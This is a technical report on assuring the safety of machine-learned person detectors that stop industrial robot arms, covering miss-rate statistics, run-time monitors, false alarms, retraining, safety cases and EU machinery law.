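A simulator can produce 9 million entries in a reasonable time, but they are evidence about real people only to the extent that the simulator matches reality. Staging the same scenes in both is one way to measure the match. The real miss rate cannot exceed the simulated miss rate plus the share of scenes in which the detector finds the simulated person but misses the real one. If 500 pairs of scenes contain no such case, that share could still be 0.6%, so even millions more simulated entries would not support a claim that the detector misses fewer than about 1 in 170 real people.

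Simulation is better for testing what happens after the detector produces its output, such as how far the arm travels before it stops. NVIDIA describes a setup where a simulator generates camera images and the safety software processes them, then sends commands back to the real system. Such a test can reveal a late stop even if the simulated people look unrealistic.

Fault injection means causing faults on purpose to see how the system reacts. In the example cell, a tester could cover a camera, delay its images or make it repeat the last one. A repeated image is the worst of these faults because a sharp picture of an empty cell looks normal even while a worker walks in. The tester can also delete the detector's reports of a worker for a set number of frames and measure how close the worker gets. This shows how many consecutive misses the cell can tolerate, a number assumed in the nine-frame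 calculation.

The test results need careful statistical interpretation. For example, Ma and colleagues recorded 173,120 samples without a close approach when they added noise to the joint sensors of their simulated arm. But those samples came from only 100 trials, and samples from the same trial are closely related, so the result is compatible with a close approach in up to 3% of trials. They also found that danger sometimes arises only a while after a fault begins, so a test has to keep recording after the fault starts.

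Trials in the plant provide the most relevant evidence. A fence or light curtain can protect the workers while the detector runs without controlling anything. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Net* describes a similar arrangement, in which camera-based detection is an assistance system used alongside conventional measures such as light barriers. Someone then has to find the detector's misses by comparing its log with that of a second sensor and reviewing any disagreements.

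A plant with ten entries an hour, 16 working hours a day and 250 working days would collect 40,000 entries in a year. If the detector missed nobody, this would suggest a miss rate below about 1 in 13,000. But the same people enter repeatedly. With 50 workers and a correlation of only 0.01 between one worker's entries, the 40,000 entries are equivalent to about 4,400 independent ones, and the upper limit on the miss rate rises to about 1 in 1,500.

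In *KoARob*, Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif tested a system that uses redundant AI methods to find people and their joints. They concluded from a real-world scenario that it can reliably detect humans and stop robots before a collision. Such a trial is good evidence that the whole system works, from the cameras to the brakes. How much it shows about reliability depends on how many times, and in how many different ways, people approach the robot. Even 100 independent approaches without a collision would only put the failure rate below 3%.

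### Certified and inspected products

At least one learned person detector for machinery is certified to a safety level. Invanta's NeuraSafe, a camera sensor, has a SIL 1 certificate from 2025 and, according to Brno Region, contains a neural network. The Czech trade weekly Technický týdeník reports that TÜV issued the certificate under EN 61508. The sensor recognises people and body parts and distinguishes them from carts and materials. A robot can slow down when someone enters a warning zone and stop when they enter a critical one.

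The weekly presents NeuraSafe as a replacement for fences, including around arms that handle heavy loads, although SIL 1 falls short of the usual PL d. Invanta said in 2025 that it was working on higher levels. Neither the weekly nor the company's announcement gives a missed-detection rate or states limits for lighting, clothing and posture, so a buyer cannot tell from them how reliably the sensor would detect a kneeling worker in a protective suit.

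LUIS Technology's *LUIS EDGE AI® CAMERA*, meant for construction and work machinery, has a different kind of approval, a certificate under the German test standards GS-Bau-70 and GS-Bau-71. The company describes its safe-AI framework as having a "certifiable architecture" under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, but this means only that the design might pass an assessment. The company states no PL or SIL for the detection.

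In June 2026, NVIDIA presented a concept, inspected by TÜV Rheinland, for automated forklifts that load trailers. Cameras in the building watch the loading area. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the software detects nobody in the area, the software mutes the forklift's own safety system. It reactivates that system as soon as it detects a worker entering. If the learned detection misses the worker, the conventional protection stays off, so the miss rate matters as much as in the example cell. NVIDIA publishes no miss rate for this concept, and TÜV Rheinland's inspection of the concept is a weaker check than certification of a finished machine.

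The humanoid maker Agility is building a human detection system on the same platform and, as of June, was still preparing for third-party certification. Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026) reports that TÜV Rheinland was also inspecting the platform's computer, operating software and sensor connection for certification readiness. These parts can all work correctly even when the trained network fails to detect a person.

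Some new products avoid the problem because they do not need to recognise people. Sensory Robotics (2026) announced a UL-certified system that measures distances in three dimensions and stops the robot when "someone or something" gets too close. In the example cell, such a system would stop the arm for every vehicle.

Even a certificate that gives an hourly failure rate may not give a miss rate. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) for Sonair's ultrasonic sensor lists PL d and 1.5 dangerous failures in 10 million hours. According to the certificate, this rate comes from failures of the sensor's parts. They fail dangerously 2,951 times in a billion hours, and the sensor's self-tests detect 2,801 of these failures, which leaves 150 in a billion hours, or 1.5 in 10 million.

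That figure is the rate at which the sensor breaks without anyone noticing. The sensor's ability to detect people appears separately, as the condition that it covers persons, body parts and objects larger than its stated detection capability. A tester can check a size limit with a few test objects, but a learned detector has no single size above which it finds everyone. BSI's description of IEC TS 62998-1, the specification for safety sensors, mentions tests for environmental influences and special attention to how dependable the detection itself is. iTeh's *Varnost strojev* (2026) lists a draft European version from the same year.

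A buyer of a learned detector should therefore ask what its hourly failure rate includes. If the rate covers only component failures, the buyer also needs the miss rate per entry for the group the detector misses most often, the number of independent entries used to measure that rate, and the time the software takes to combine its frames.

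## Watching the robot in use and controlling further learning

A miss rate measured before delivery is valid only while conditions in the plant resemble those in the test. Once the robot is installed, the plant operator has to confirm on site that conditions are within the ODD, watch for any that fall outside it, and respond to them. The operator also has to record what happened, correct any weaknesses found, and approve each change before it controls the arm.

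### Accepting the robot on site

Installing a robot changes the lighting and camera angles, and either change can make learned software perform worse. In simulated tests for *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), the success rate on a set of long tasks fell from 79% to 60% after lighting changes and to 34% after camera changes.

The safety officer first measures every limit in the ODD, on every shift. Workers then approach the arm along the routes and with the loads they will use in normal work, while a fence or light curtain protects them. A few dozen approaches can expose a badly aimed camera or outdated software, but they provide little evidence about the failure rate. The installer should also save images of the empty cell from each camera for later comparison.

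Acceptance is also a good time to collect the data for setting the monitors that will watch the robot. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) suggests doing this during validation, before the robot starts work, and warns against including bad runs. If the data include a run in which the robot damages a box, the monitor may treat damaged boxes as normal.

The plant should repeat the relevant checks whenever it moves a camera, replaces the lamps or changes its packaging.

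### What a monitor can check

A run-time monitor is software that checks, while the robot works, whether the learned component can still be trusted. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds of monitor: those that check the ODD, those that look for input unlike the training data, and those that look for signs of error in the network. The table adds sensor health and disagreement to these three and lists suggested checks for the example cell.

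| Monitor | Check | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor health | Every camera delivers new, sharp images, with the floor markings in the right place | A worker behind a stack of pallets |
| ODD limits | The light meter reads 300 to 1,000 lux | Unusual clothing in good light |
| Disagreement | Cameras with a clear view of the same spot report the same thing there | A worker whom the detector misses in every view |
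| Unfamiliar input | Brightness and other image properties lie in the range of the training images | A kneeling worker in an otherwise ordinary image |
| Signs of error | The network's internal values look as they do when it detects people correctly | Errors unlike any used to build the monitor |

The limits of the operational design domain (ODD) are easiest to monitor when they are measurable. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers a railway case, sets limits on image brightness and allows the part to be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted by up to 5 millimetres. Such limits are not enough on their own because, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out, input can be unfamiliar even inside the ODD.

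Dario and colleagues built a simple monitor that detects unfamiliar images in a runway-finding system. It measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edge detail. It rejects an image if any of the four is more extreme than in nearly all the training images. If each limit cuts off 1% of ordinary images, the four together can reject up to 4%. At 25 images a second, that is up to one rejected image every second, so a robot could not stop for each one.

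Comparing results over time is more useful than comparing two networks that learned from the same images. If the detector loses a worker in the middle of the floor, the software can keep treating the worker as present until a camera records them leaving or somebody checks the cell. This would protect a person who walks in upright and then kneels, but not someone the detector never found.

The detector's own score cannot replace these monitors. *TRIM* (2026) adds that when the detector misses an object, it may produce no candidate detection, so there is no score to check.

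Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to reject images in which a detector has probably missed a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of a large general-purpose image network. On everyday photographs, the detector alone missed 35.7% of people. With the monitor set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector missed 15.5% of people in the images the monitor accepted. Three general measures of unfamiliarity lowered the rate only to about 35%. In images with rain, snow or fog, the monitor lowered it from 33.9% to 28.6%.

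The test photographs contained four people on average, and one missed person made an image count as unsafe. Part of the gain may therefore come from rejecting crowded scenes, which would not help a lone worker in a robot cell. The monitor also doesn't find the missed person, so the arm has to react to a rejected image as if someone were there. Running a second large network takes time, which adds to the protective separation distance.

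### Setting the alarm threshold

Many monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from a sample of good runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 such runs. If their highest scores range from 0.21 to 0.62, the threshold is 0.62.

If the next good run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest of all, so the false-alarm rate is 5%. With N good runs and a target rate α, the threshold is the score in place

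(N + 1) × (1 − α),

counted from the lowest and rounded up. A target of 1% takes at least 99 good runs.

This guarantee holds only on average over all the samples the engineer might have drawn. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) shows that many individual thresholds miss the target. With 19 runs, there is a 38% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 5%, and a 14% chance that it is above 10%. The method also gives no guarantee about how many failures the monitor catches, since it uses only good runs.

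The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) set thresholds for a two-armed robot under familiar conditions, then gave it a crumpled towel to fold, or a green towel to wipe with instead of a white or grey one. The monitors sometimes flagged most runs as failures, including successful ones. Some of the successful runs were slow and jerky, so Xu and colleagues suggest that perhaps they should count as failures. Adding runs under changed conditions to the sample helps, but *SAFECAST* (2026) notes that this does not restore the formal guarantee for other changes.

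### How well failure detectors work

Most of these monitors watch learned policies and warn when the robot is failing at its task, for example by dropping a part. They could make a dropped load less dangerous, but they don't detect people.

FAIL-Detect, the method of Xu and colleagues, learns only from successful runs. With the best score for each setting, its balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left alone. At 76%, FAIL-Detect could, for example, catch 76% of failures and interrupt 24% of successful runs.

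*SAFE* (2025) trains on both successes and failures, and reads the internal values of a vision-language-action model in under a millisecond. On simulated tasks that were new to it, the better of its two versions scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 78% of the time. Its alarms sometimes came before a person would have stepped in. But *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) found that this version's alarms came late in three of four settings, and in one of them they were late by an average of 27% of the run's length. *FailureSpot* (2026) reports that its alarms came before the average start of failure at its most accurate setting. According to *ReAP* (2026), earlier warnings often come with more false alarms or fewer failures caught.

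Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained their monitor on the moments before a failure instead of the whole run. They chose its threshold to limit both false alarms and late or missed alarms. If no threshold could meet both targets, the method gave none, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, depending on the targets. On unfamiliar tasks, the method met the false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of the remaining experiments, compared with at most 21% for older methods.

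Refusing is useful because the engineer learns before installation that the monitor isn't good enough. Detection is still weak. On a real robot with an unfamiliar task, the monitor caught 26% of failures in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would catch up to 20%.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested in simulation whether acting on alarms is worthwhile. One monitor raised an alarm when the gripper had hardly moved for a while. It caught 88% of one policy's failures, on average at step 133 of 220, and interrupted 7.25% of good runs against a target of 5%. A learned monitor modelled on SAFE with the same target interrupted 26.5% of good runs.

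### Needless stops and bypassed safeguards

Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms if real failures are rare. Podolinsky and colleagues give the probability that an alarm is real as

πβ ÷ (πβ + (1 − π)α),

where π is the share of runs that fail, β the share of failures caught and α the share of good runs interrupted. With the 4% failure rate of the Mercedes-Benz trial, a monitor that catches 80% of failures and interrupts 5% of good runs would be right in 40% of its alarms. If a person detector misses 1 worker in 1,000 entries, and a monitor catches 90% of these misses with false alarms in 5% of the other entries, fewer than 2 alarms in 100 are real.

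An arm that handles one part a minute completes 480 cycles in an eight-hour shift. If each needless stop takes two minutes to clear, the cost is:

| False alarms per good cycle | Needless stops per 480 cycles | Time to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 1 minute |
| 1% | 5 | 10 minutes |
| 5% | 24 | 48 minutes |
| 7.25% | 35 | 70 minutes |
| 26.5% | 127 | More than 4 hours |

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the highest tolerable rate of false alarms when an alarm stops the run and triggers a reset. They assumed that a reset takes as long as ten ordinary runs. For the monitor that caught 88% of failures, the limit was 1% of good runs. Even for an ideal monitor that recognised every failure immediately, it was only 2.0% to 3.3%. These limits account for lost time but not injuries. If an alarm can prevent an injury, many more needless stops are worth accepting, although the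 people who clear them may disagree.

An operator who has cleared fifty false alarms has good reason to expect the next one to be false. Checking it properly means walking round the cell and looking behind the arm, with no reduction in the production target. Pressing the reset button without looking saves a minute and nearly always causes no harm. Someone may then raise the threshold or tape over a sensor. Zimmermann and colleagues call this loss of attention alarm fatigue and treat it as a key challenge for monitors.

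Discipline alone is unlikely to keep workers from bypassing safeguards that stop the robot needlessly. The plant should count needless stops from the first day and treat a bypassed safeguard as a sign of a design fault. The arm can slow down at a low alarm level and stop only at a higher one, if the separation distance allows for the delay. Software can also filter out harmless anomalies. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) uses a second model to check each anomaly and pass on only those that threaten the task. Such a filter can also discard a real danger, so it needs its own tests.

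If the cell has an independent laser scanner, the arm need not stop when a camera image is doubtful. It can rely on the scanner until the cameras recover, although it will then stop for vehicles too.

### When stopping is not safe

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, warns that stopping an action midway can create risks of its own, and recommends approved exit states for robots. An exit state is the condition in which the robot should end up when it loses permission to continue. For a fixed arm with an empty gripper, that is usually a monitored stop. Some other cases need more thought:

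| Situation | Danger of simply stopping | Possible exit state |
|---|---|---|
| The arm holds a heavy casting overhead | Someone walks under it, or a vacuum gripper slowly loses its grip | Lower the casting onto a support if the way is clear, otherwise hold it and keep people out |
| The arm presses a hand against a fixture | The hand stays trapped | Release the force and back away slowly |
| A hot tool rests on a part | The part starts to burn | Switch off the heat and lift the tool if nobody is near |

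An exit movement can also hurt someone, so the learned component should not choose it, and a conventional sensor should confirm that the path is clear.

Recovery movements also need testing with each robot. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had a simulated arm freeze, lower and release any load, retract, and try again. For one policy, 14 of 66 failed runs contained a moment from which continuing would probably have succeeded. With the recovery movement as an option, that number rose to 34. For a deliberately weakened policy, the same movement reduced the number from 51 of 87 to 41.

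Gill-Lakhowal suggests withdrawing the robot's permission at random points and comparing its behaviour with the approved plan. If the dangerous part takes up 2% of a cycle's duration, testers need about 150 random stops for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. It is quicker to add deliberate stops at the moments that look most dangerous on paper.

### Three ways to handle further learning

Steijn and colleagues distinguish machines that learn only during design from machines that keep learning at work, and aim their proposed safety requirements mainly at the latter. In practice, a plant has three options:

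| Regime | What can change | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen after release | The plant, but not the software | The ODD and the acceptance tests, after each change in the plant |
| Retrained offline and approved again | The software, at known dates | The new version on every group of people, its speed, its monitors and the complete stop |
| Continuous learning within fixed limits | The software, at any time | The limits, against the worst behaviour that learning could produce, and each update automatically |

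A frozen detector is the easiest to assess, but its known weaknesses stay in place and the plant drifts away from its training data.

Offline retraining can correct this. *MonitorVLM-v2* (2026) describes software that checks workplace video for breaches of safety rules. Its developers retrained it in four rounds, adding 500 checked examples from the site each time, and its accuracy rose from 69.8% to 77.2% overall. A version without retraining stayed at about 70%.

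A better average can hide a worse result for a rare group. Suppose 1 in 500 people who enter the example cell wears a fire protection suit. Retraining lowers the miss rate for everyone else from 2% to 1% but raises it for people in suits from 5% to 50%. The overall rate falls from 2.0% to 1.1%, so the new version looks almost twice as good. A random test set of 1,000 entries would contain about two people in suits, too few to reveal the change.

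After retraining, the team should run the old and new versions of the network on the same recordings and look at every person whom the old version found and the new one misses. For each critical group, it also needs fresh recordings that were not used in the retraining. Any monitor that reads the network's internal values needs a new threshold, because retraining changes those values. Podolinsky and colleagues' monitor trains in about seven seconds, so the computation is quick, but someone still has to collect new runs and check the result. The plant should then try the new version in one protected cell before using it elsewhere, and keep the old one ready.

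Continuous learning remains ruled out for the detector that stops the arm. Even where conventional limits keep any learned behaviour safe, the robot can learn to repeat its own mistakes. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) describes failed runs that the robot's own check records as successes, so that they enter the training data as good examples. A detector that learned from its own labels would have the same problem, because each worker it mistook for a vehicle would become another training example of a vehicle.

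Small losses can also add up. If the automatic check lets each update raise the miss rate by 0.1 percentage points, 50 updates can raise it by 5 points. The check should always compare a new version with the one the assessor approved, not with the previous one.

For the example cell, the best compromise is probably to retrain the detector offline a few times a year, or after a serious finding. It stays fixed between approvals, so everyone knows which version was running on a given day.

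### What to record

After an accident, an investigator has to find out whether the sensor, the detector, its training data or something else was at fault. Each possibility needs its own records:

| Possible cause | Useful records |
|---|---|
| Sensor | Raw images and depth data from every camera, health checks, cleaning dates |
| Detector | All its scores, including those below the threshold, and its version |
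| Training data | The exact images and labels used for that version |
| Monitor | Its scores, its thresholds and who changed them |
| Controller or brakes | The arm's position and speed, the calculated separation distance, the times of the stop command and the standstill |
| Plant | Light levels, resets, bypassed safeguards, recent changes to the layout |

All devices need a common clock. If the camera's clock and the controller's differ by 0.2 seconds, a walking worker appears 32 centimetres from where they were when the robot stopped, so a timely stop can look late.

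Three video streams of 5 megabits a second each fill about 54 gigabytes in an eight-hour shift. Few plants will want to keep all of that, and workers may object if they do. A buffer of the last two minutes needs only about 225 megabytes, and the system can save it after an incident. An incident can go unnoticed, though, because no alarm goes off if the detector misses a worker and the arm doesn't touch them. The system should therefore also save the buffer when a laser scanner picks up something close to the arm and the detector finds nobody. A button on the wall would let workers save it themselves.

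### Learning from near misses

A near miss in the example cell is any moment when the arm fails to stop in time for a person but does not hit them. One confirmed near miss is strong evidence that the detector fails more often than once in 3 million entries. At that rate, a busy cell with 40,000 entries a year would have only a 1.3% chance of any near misses in a year. After one confirmed near miss, the plant should therefore run the arm behind a conventional safeguard until it has found the cause.

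The recordings around an alarm or near miss are also the best source of new data. Xu and colleagues suggest examining them to identify types of failure, so that the team doesn't have to list every type in advance. If the robot failed to detect a worker with a box, the team would stage similar scenes with other people, boxes and angles, and keep some of them for testing.

Fewer reported near misses can mean that the robot has become safer or that people have stopped reporting. Comparing the reports with the cases that the scanner found automatically helps to distinguish the two. People will quickly stop reporting if the first person to press the button gets into trouble for standing in the wrong place.

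### What workers should know and be asked

Workers need to know where the detector is weak, for example with people who kneel or wear a protective suit. They should also know that a stopped arm doesn't prove the detector has seen them, since it may have stopped for someone else. After an update, they need to know what has changed, because habits that were safe with the old version may not be safe with the new one. They and their representatives should know what the cameras record, who can watch the recordings and when the plant deletes them. Workers are more likely to report honestly if the plant promises in writing not to use the recordings to judge their performance.

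The plant should ask workers which stops seem needless, which jobs the ODD leaves out and where people take shortcuts. In a virtual-reality experiment with a mobile robot, Coroiu and colleagues found that feedback people volunteered reflected their sense of safety better than feedback the system requested. A button or an open channel to the safety officer may therefore reveal more than a monthly questionnaire.

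Workers may feel safe beside an arm whose detector regularly misses them, but they also know things that the logs don't contain, such as why everyone on the late shift walks behind the vehicles. Workers' representatives should see the counts of near misses and bypassed safeguards, and have a say before a new version goes into service.

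## The safety argument, the standards and the law

By the time an assessor sees the example cell, its developers have produced a risk assessment, an ODD, a data plan, test results and monitoring records. These documents can all be correct and the arm still unsafe, for instance if the tests measured misses per image but the requirement limits misses per approach. A safety argument, also called an assurance case, connects the documents. It starts with a claim about the whole cell, divides it into smaller claims and supports each of those with evidence.

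### The AMLAS method

The four data qualities used earlier for the example cell come from AMLAS, which the University of York published in 2021. AMLAS covers the whole safety argument for a learned component in six stages. At each stage, the developers carry out set activities, keep the results as evidence and fill in a template for that part of the argument.

| Stage | What the developers have to show | Evidence for the example cell |
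|---|---|---|
| Scoping | What the detector does in the cell, and what else protects the worker | Hazard analysis, ODD, plan of the cell |
| Requirements | The limits on the detector follow from the limits on the whole cell | Derivation of the permitted misses per approach |
| Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Coverage plan, label audit |
| Learning | The chosen network and threshold suit the requirements | Training log, comparison of versions |
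| Verification | The detector meets its requirements on data that did not shape it | Results for each group of people, robustness tests |
| Deployment | It still meets them with the real cameras, controller and brakes | Acceptance on site, injected faults, monitors |

The stages form a loop. If the team finds during verification that the detector misses kneeling workers, it goes back to the data, or to the requirements if nobody had thought of kneeling. The safety case for the car that brakes for pedestrians follows the whole method.

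AMLAS takes the safety requirements of the whole system as given. If the risk assessment specified PL b when the arm needed PL d, a team could complete all six stages correctly and still produce a good argument for the wrong target. The assessor therefore has to check the risk assessment separately.

### A claim tree for the example cell

The top claim below is the risk assessment's requirement for each approach. PL b allows ten dangerous failures per million hours. If the controller and brakes meet PL d, they account for at most one of these, which leaves nine for the detector. At 30 approaches an hour, the detector is allowed 0.3 dangerous failures per million approaches, or about 1 in 3.3 million.

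| Claim | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Within the ODD, with at most 30 approaches an hour, the arm fails to stop in time in no more than 1 in 3 million approaches | Claims 1.1 to 1.4 | No better than the weakest of them |
| 1.1 The plant stays within the ODD | Measurements on every shift, monitors | Good for light and speed, weaker for clothing and loads |
| 1.2 The detector fails to report a person in time in no more than 1 in 3.3 million approaches | Claims 1.2.1 to 1.2.3 | Weakest link |
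| 1.2.1 The data cover the ODD | Coverage plan, label audit | Moderate, because the plan covers mostly pairs of conditions |
| 1.2.2 The detector misses few enough people in every group | 3,000 independent approaches per group without a miss | Supports about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1.2.3 The test results carry over to the plant | A trial behind a light curtain | Moderate, because the same workers enter repeatedly |
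| 1.3 Once the detector reports a person, the arm stops before contact | Calculation for PL d, measured stopping distance | Strong |
| 1.4 Nobody changes the detector, cameras or layout without new tests | Version records, approval procedure | Depends on the plant's discipline |

Claim 1.2 requires a miss rate more than 3,000 times lower than the tests in 1.2.2 can support. The argument fails there, so an assessor should not accept the top claim, however good the other evidence is.

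To close a gap of that size, the developers have to change the cell itself, for example by adding an independent sensor or slowing the arm, rather than add paperwork under claim 1.2. If a laser scanner can take over stopping the arm, claim 1.2 becomes a claim about the scanner, which is much easier to test.

A tree can also look stronger than it is because doubts add up. The table has six claims with evidence of their own (1.1, 1.2.1, 1.2.2, 1.2.3, 1.3 and 1.4). If the developers were 95% confident in each, they could be sure of only about 70% confidence that all six are true. (If the doubts were independent, it would be 74%.)

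### Looking for evidence against the claim

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, has long objected that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will find some because every system works most of the time. An analyst who sets out to show that the system is dangerous looks for evidence in other places.

In 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft type had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left many hazards open or unclassified. But he also concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk, so the accident is stronger evidence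 against careless safety cases than against the method.

The usual reply to Leveson is to build the search for counter-evidence into the argument. Next to each claim, the developers record what would show it to be false, who looked for that and what they found. For claim 1.2.2, the plant could ask people from outside the team to spend a day trying to get past the detector, with the arm switched off, using any posture, clothing or load that the ODD allows. A hundred such attempts will probably reveal more about the detector's weaknesses than a thousand ordinary walks across the floor.

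Selective reporting can undermine the statistics in claim 1.2.2. One scientist told Steijn and colleagues that developers often test a robot in several ways but do not always publish the tests in which it did badly. A detector that misses 1 person in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 3,000 approaches without a miss. If the team makes a small change after each failure and tries again, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tests, even if none of the changes help. An assessor who sees only the last test will be misled. The team can prevent this by registering each test plan with the assessor beforehand and handing over every result.

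Independent review is the other part of the reply, but it is less reliable than it sounds. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had not done the job properly. A reviewer who receives only the finished argument tends to check whether its parts are consistent. It is better to let the reviewer choose some of the test scenes and watch the raw recordings of the misses.

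### What the robot standards cover

ISO 10218 is the main standard for industrial robots. ISO revised both parts in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the finished application or cell. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) limits Part 1 to significant hazards that arise in intended use and under specified conditions of foreseeable misuse, and excludes robots that the public can access.

ISO 10218's requirements for safety functions apply whether the software was programmed or trained. A learned detector that stops the arm has to meet the performance level for that stop, but neither ISO 10218 nor ISO 13849-1 gives a method for showing that a trained network does so. ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American national standard, adopts both parts of ISO 10218 and has the same gap.

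In Europe, a standard becomes a harmonised standard when the European Commission lists it in the Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a machine built to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. IBF Solutions, which makes software for CE marking, reports that both parts of the 2025 edition were listed on 7 September 2026. Until then, it had seemed doubtful that they would be listed.

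That listing is under the Machinery Directive of 2006, which a new law replaces on 20 January 2027, so its benefit lasts about four and a half months. The Commission intends to relist the existing standards under the new law. According to the draft minutes in the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), experts were reviewing around 670 of them in April, and the Commission planned to add restrictions where a standard does not cover new requirements, such as those on AI safety. A manufacturer of the example cell may therefore be able to rely on ISO 10218 for the arm, the emergency stop and the speed limits, but probably not for the detector.

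ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification that will apply to the detector itself, is in development. It turns the approach of TR 5469, the report that grades uses of AI from A1 to D, into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* gives the scope of Part 1 as AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe, and AI that helps engineers design or check safety functions. In the example cell, these would be the detector that stops the arm, a laser scanner that safeguards an arm controlled by a learned motion planner, and a program that proposes the scanner's protective fields.

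Part 3 contains examples of application. According to ISO/IEC, it was a committee draft in 2026, and the comment period closed on 11 April. After that stage, a technical specification still needs a ballot on the final draft before publication. Even after publication, following Part 3 would create a legal presumption of conformity in Europe only if the Commission listed a European version.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

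The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Machinery Regulation, takes over on 20 January 2027. It applies to anyone who sells a machine in the EU and to a plant that builds a cell for its own use. The installation at Fraunhofer IKS would probably be exempt because the Regulation excludes machines designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, but a copy of the installation in a factory would not be exempt.

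Most manufacturers may assess their own machines and attach the CE marking themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists six categories that always need an assessment by a notified body, a third party that a member state has approved to do this. Four of the categories are conventional products, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. In the second case, the notified body has to assess only the learned system, so the manufacturer can still assess the arm and its brakes.

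The Commission can add a category to this list if the category presents a serious risk and meets at least one further condition. Learned detectors now meet two such conditions, because they lack harmonised standards and it is uncertain how to assess the risk of such a new technology.

The Regulation also sets three duties for the controls of self-evolving machines that work with varying levels of autonomy.

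The controls must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. A conventional software limit on the arm's reach would meet the movement-space requirement, even if a learned planner working within that limit kept changing. The limit would not help keep the machine to its defined task, as the hypothetical welding robot illustrates.

The Regulation requires that the machine be able to record data on its safety-related decisions and that these data be kept for a year. Their only purpose is to show an authority, on request, that the machine conforms. The Regulation does not mention the raw images that an investigator would need.

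The Regulation also requires that it be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe. For a detector that is frozen after release, the correction could be a retrained version, or a lower speed for the arm until one is ready. The Regulation sets no time limit for making the correction.

Some other duties apply to every machine. The manufacturer has to keep a log of interventions and of safety software versions for five years after each upload, and the machine must be able to identify the safety software installed on it. The controls must prevent any change to settings or rules that could lead to danger, including changes that the machine makes while it learns. The risk assessment must cover hazards from any way the manufacturer intends the machine's behaviour to evolve. If sensor data control safety-related operations, the technical file must describe the system's data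 and testing where appropriate.

A plant that itself retrains the detector may take on the manufacturer's duties. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) requires whoever makes a substantial modification to carry out a new conformity assessment. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a hazard or raises a risk, and it makes certain new protective measures necessary, such as a guard or sensor that requires changes to the safety controls.

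The last condition leaves a gap when an increase in risk goes unnoticed. If retraining makes the detector worse at finding people in protective suits and nobody notices, nobody will see a need for a new guard, so nobody will treat the update as a substantial modification. A manufacturer can avoid most of this uncertainty by planning for updates from the start and describing in the technical file which tests each new version has to pass.

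### Whether a frozen detector counts

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The term clearly covers a detector that keeps learning on the factory floor. But most learned components, including the detector in the example cell, stop changing before delivery, and whether the term covers them is disputed.

Intertek (2025) argues that they count. On this reading, behaviour that emerged from learning qualifies whenever the learning took place, because a trained network is hard to predict even when its parameters no longer change. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems, so it benefits if more products need assessment.

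The purpose of the list supports Intertek's reading, because a frozen detector can miss a worker with a box just as a learning one can, and no harmonised standard covers either. The wording supports it less. If every trained network had self-evolving behaviour, that phrase would add nothing to the adjacent "using machine learning approaches". "Evolving" also suggests ongoing change, and the preamble to the Regulation describes machines that "can learn to perform new actions". Intertek's example, a frozen network that recognises patterns it has not seen before, shows that training produced useful behaviour, but not that the behaviour evolves by itself.

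The consequences depend on who sells the detector:

| Case | If frozen detectors count | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier sells the detector separately | A notified body must assess it | It is still a device for detecting people, so the supplier may assess it alone only if harmonised standards cover all relevant requirements |
| The maker of the cell builds it in | A notified body must assess the detector | The maker can probably assess it alone |

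The Regulation also lists products that need a notified body unless the manufacturer fully applies suitable harmonised standards, and this second list includes protective devices that detect people. As long as the standards carry restrictions for AI, the supplier will probably need a notified body whichever way the first row is read.

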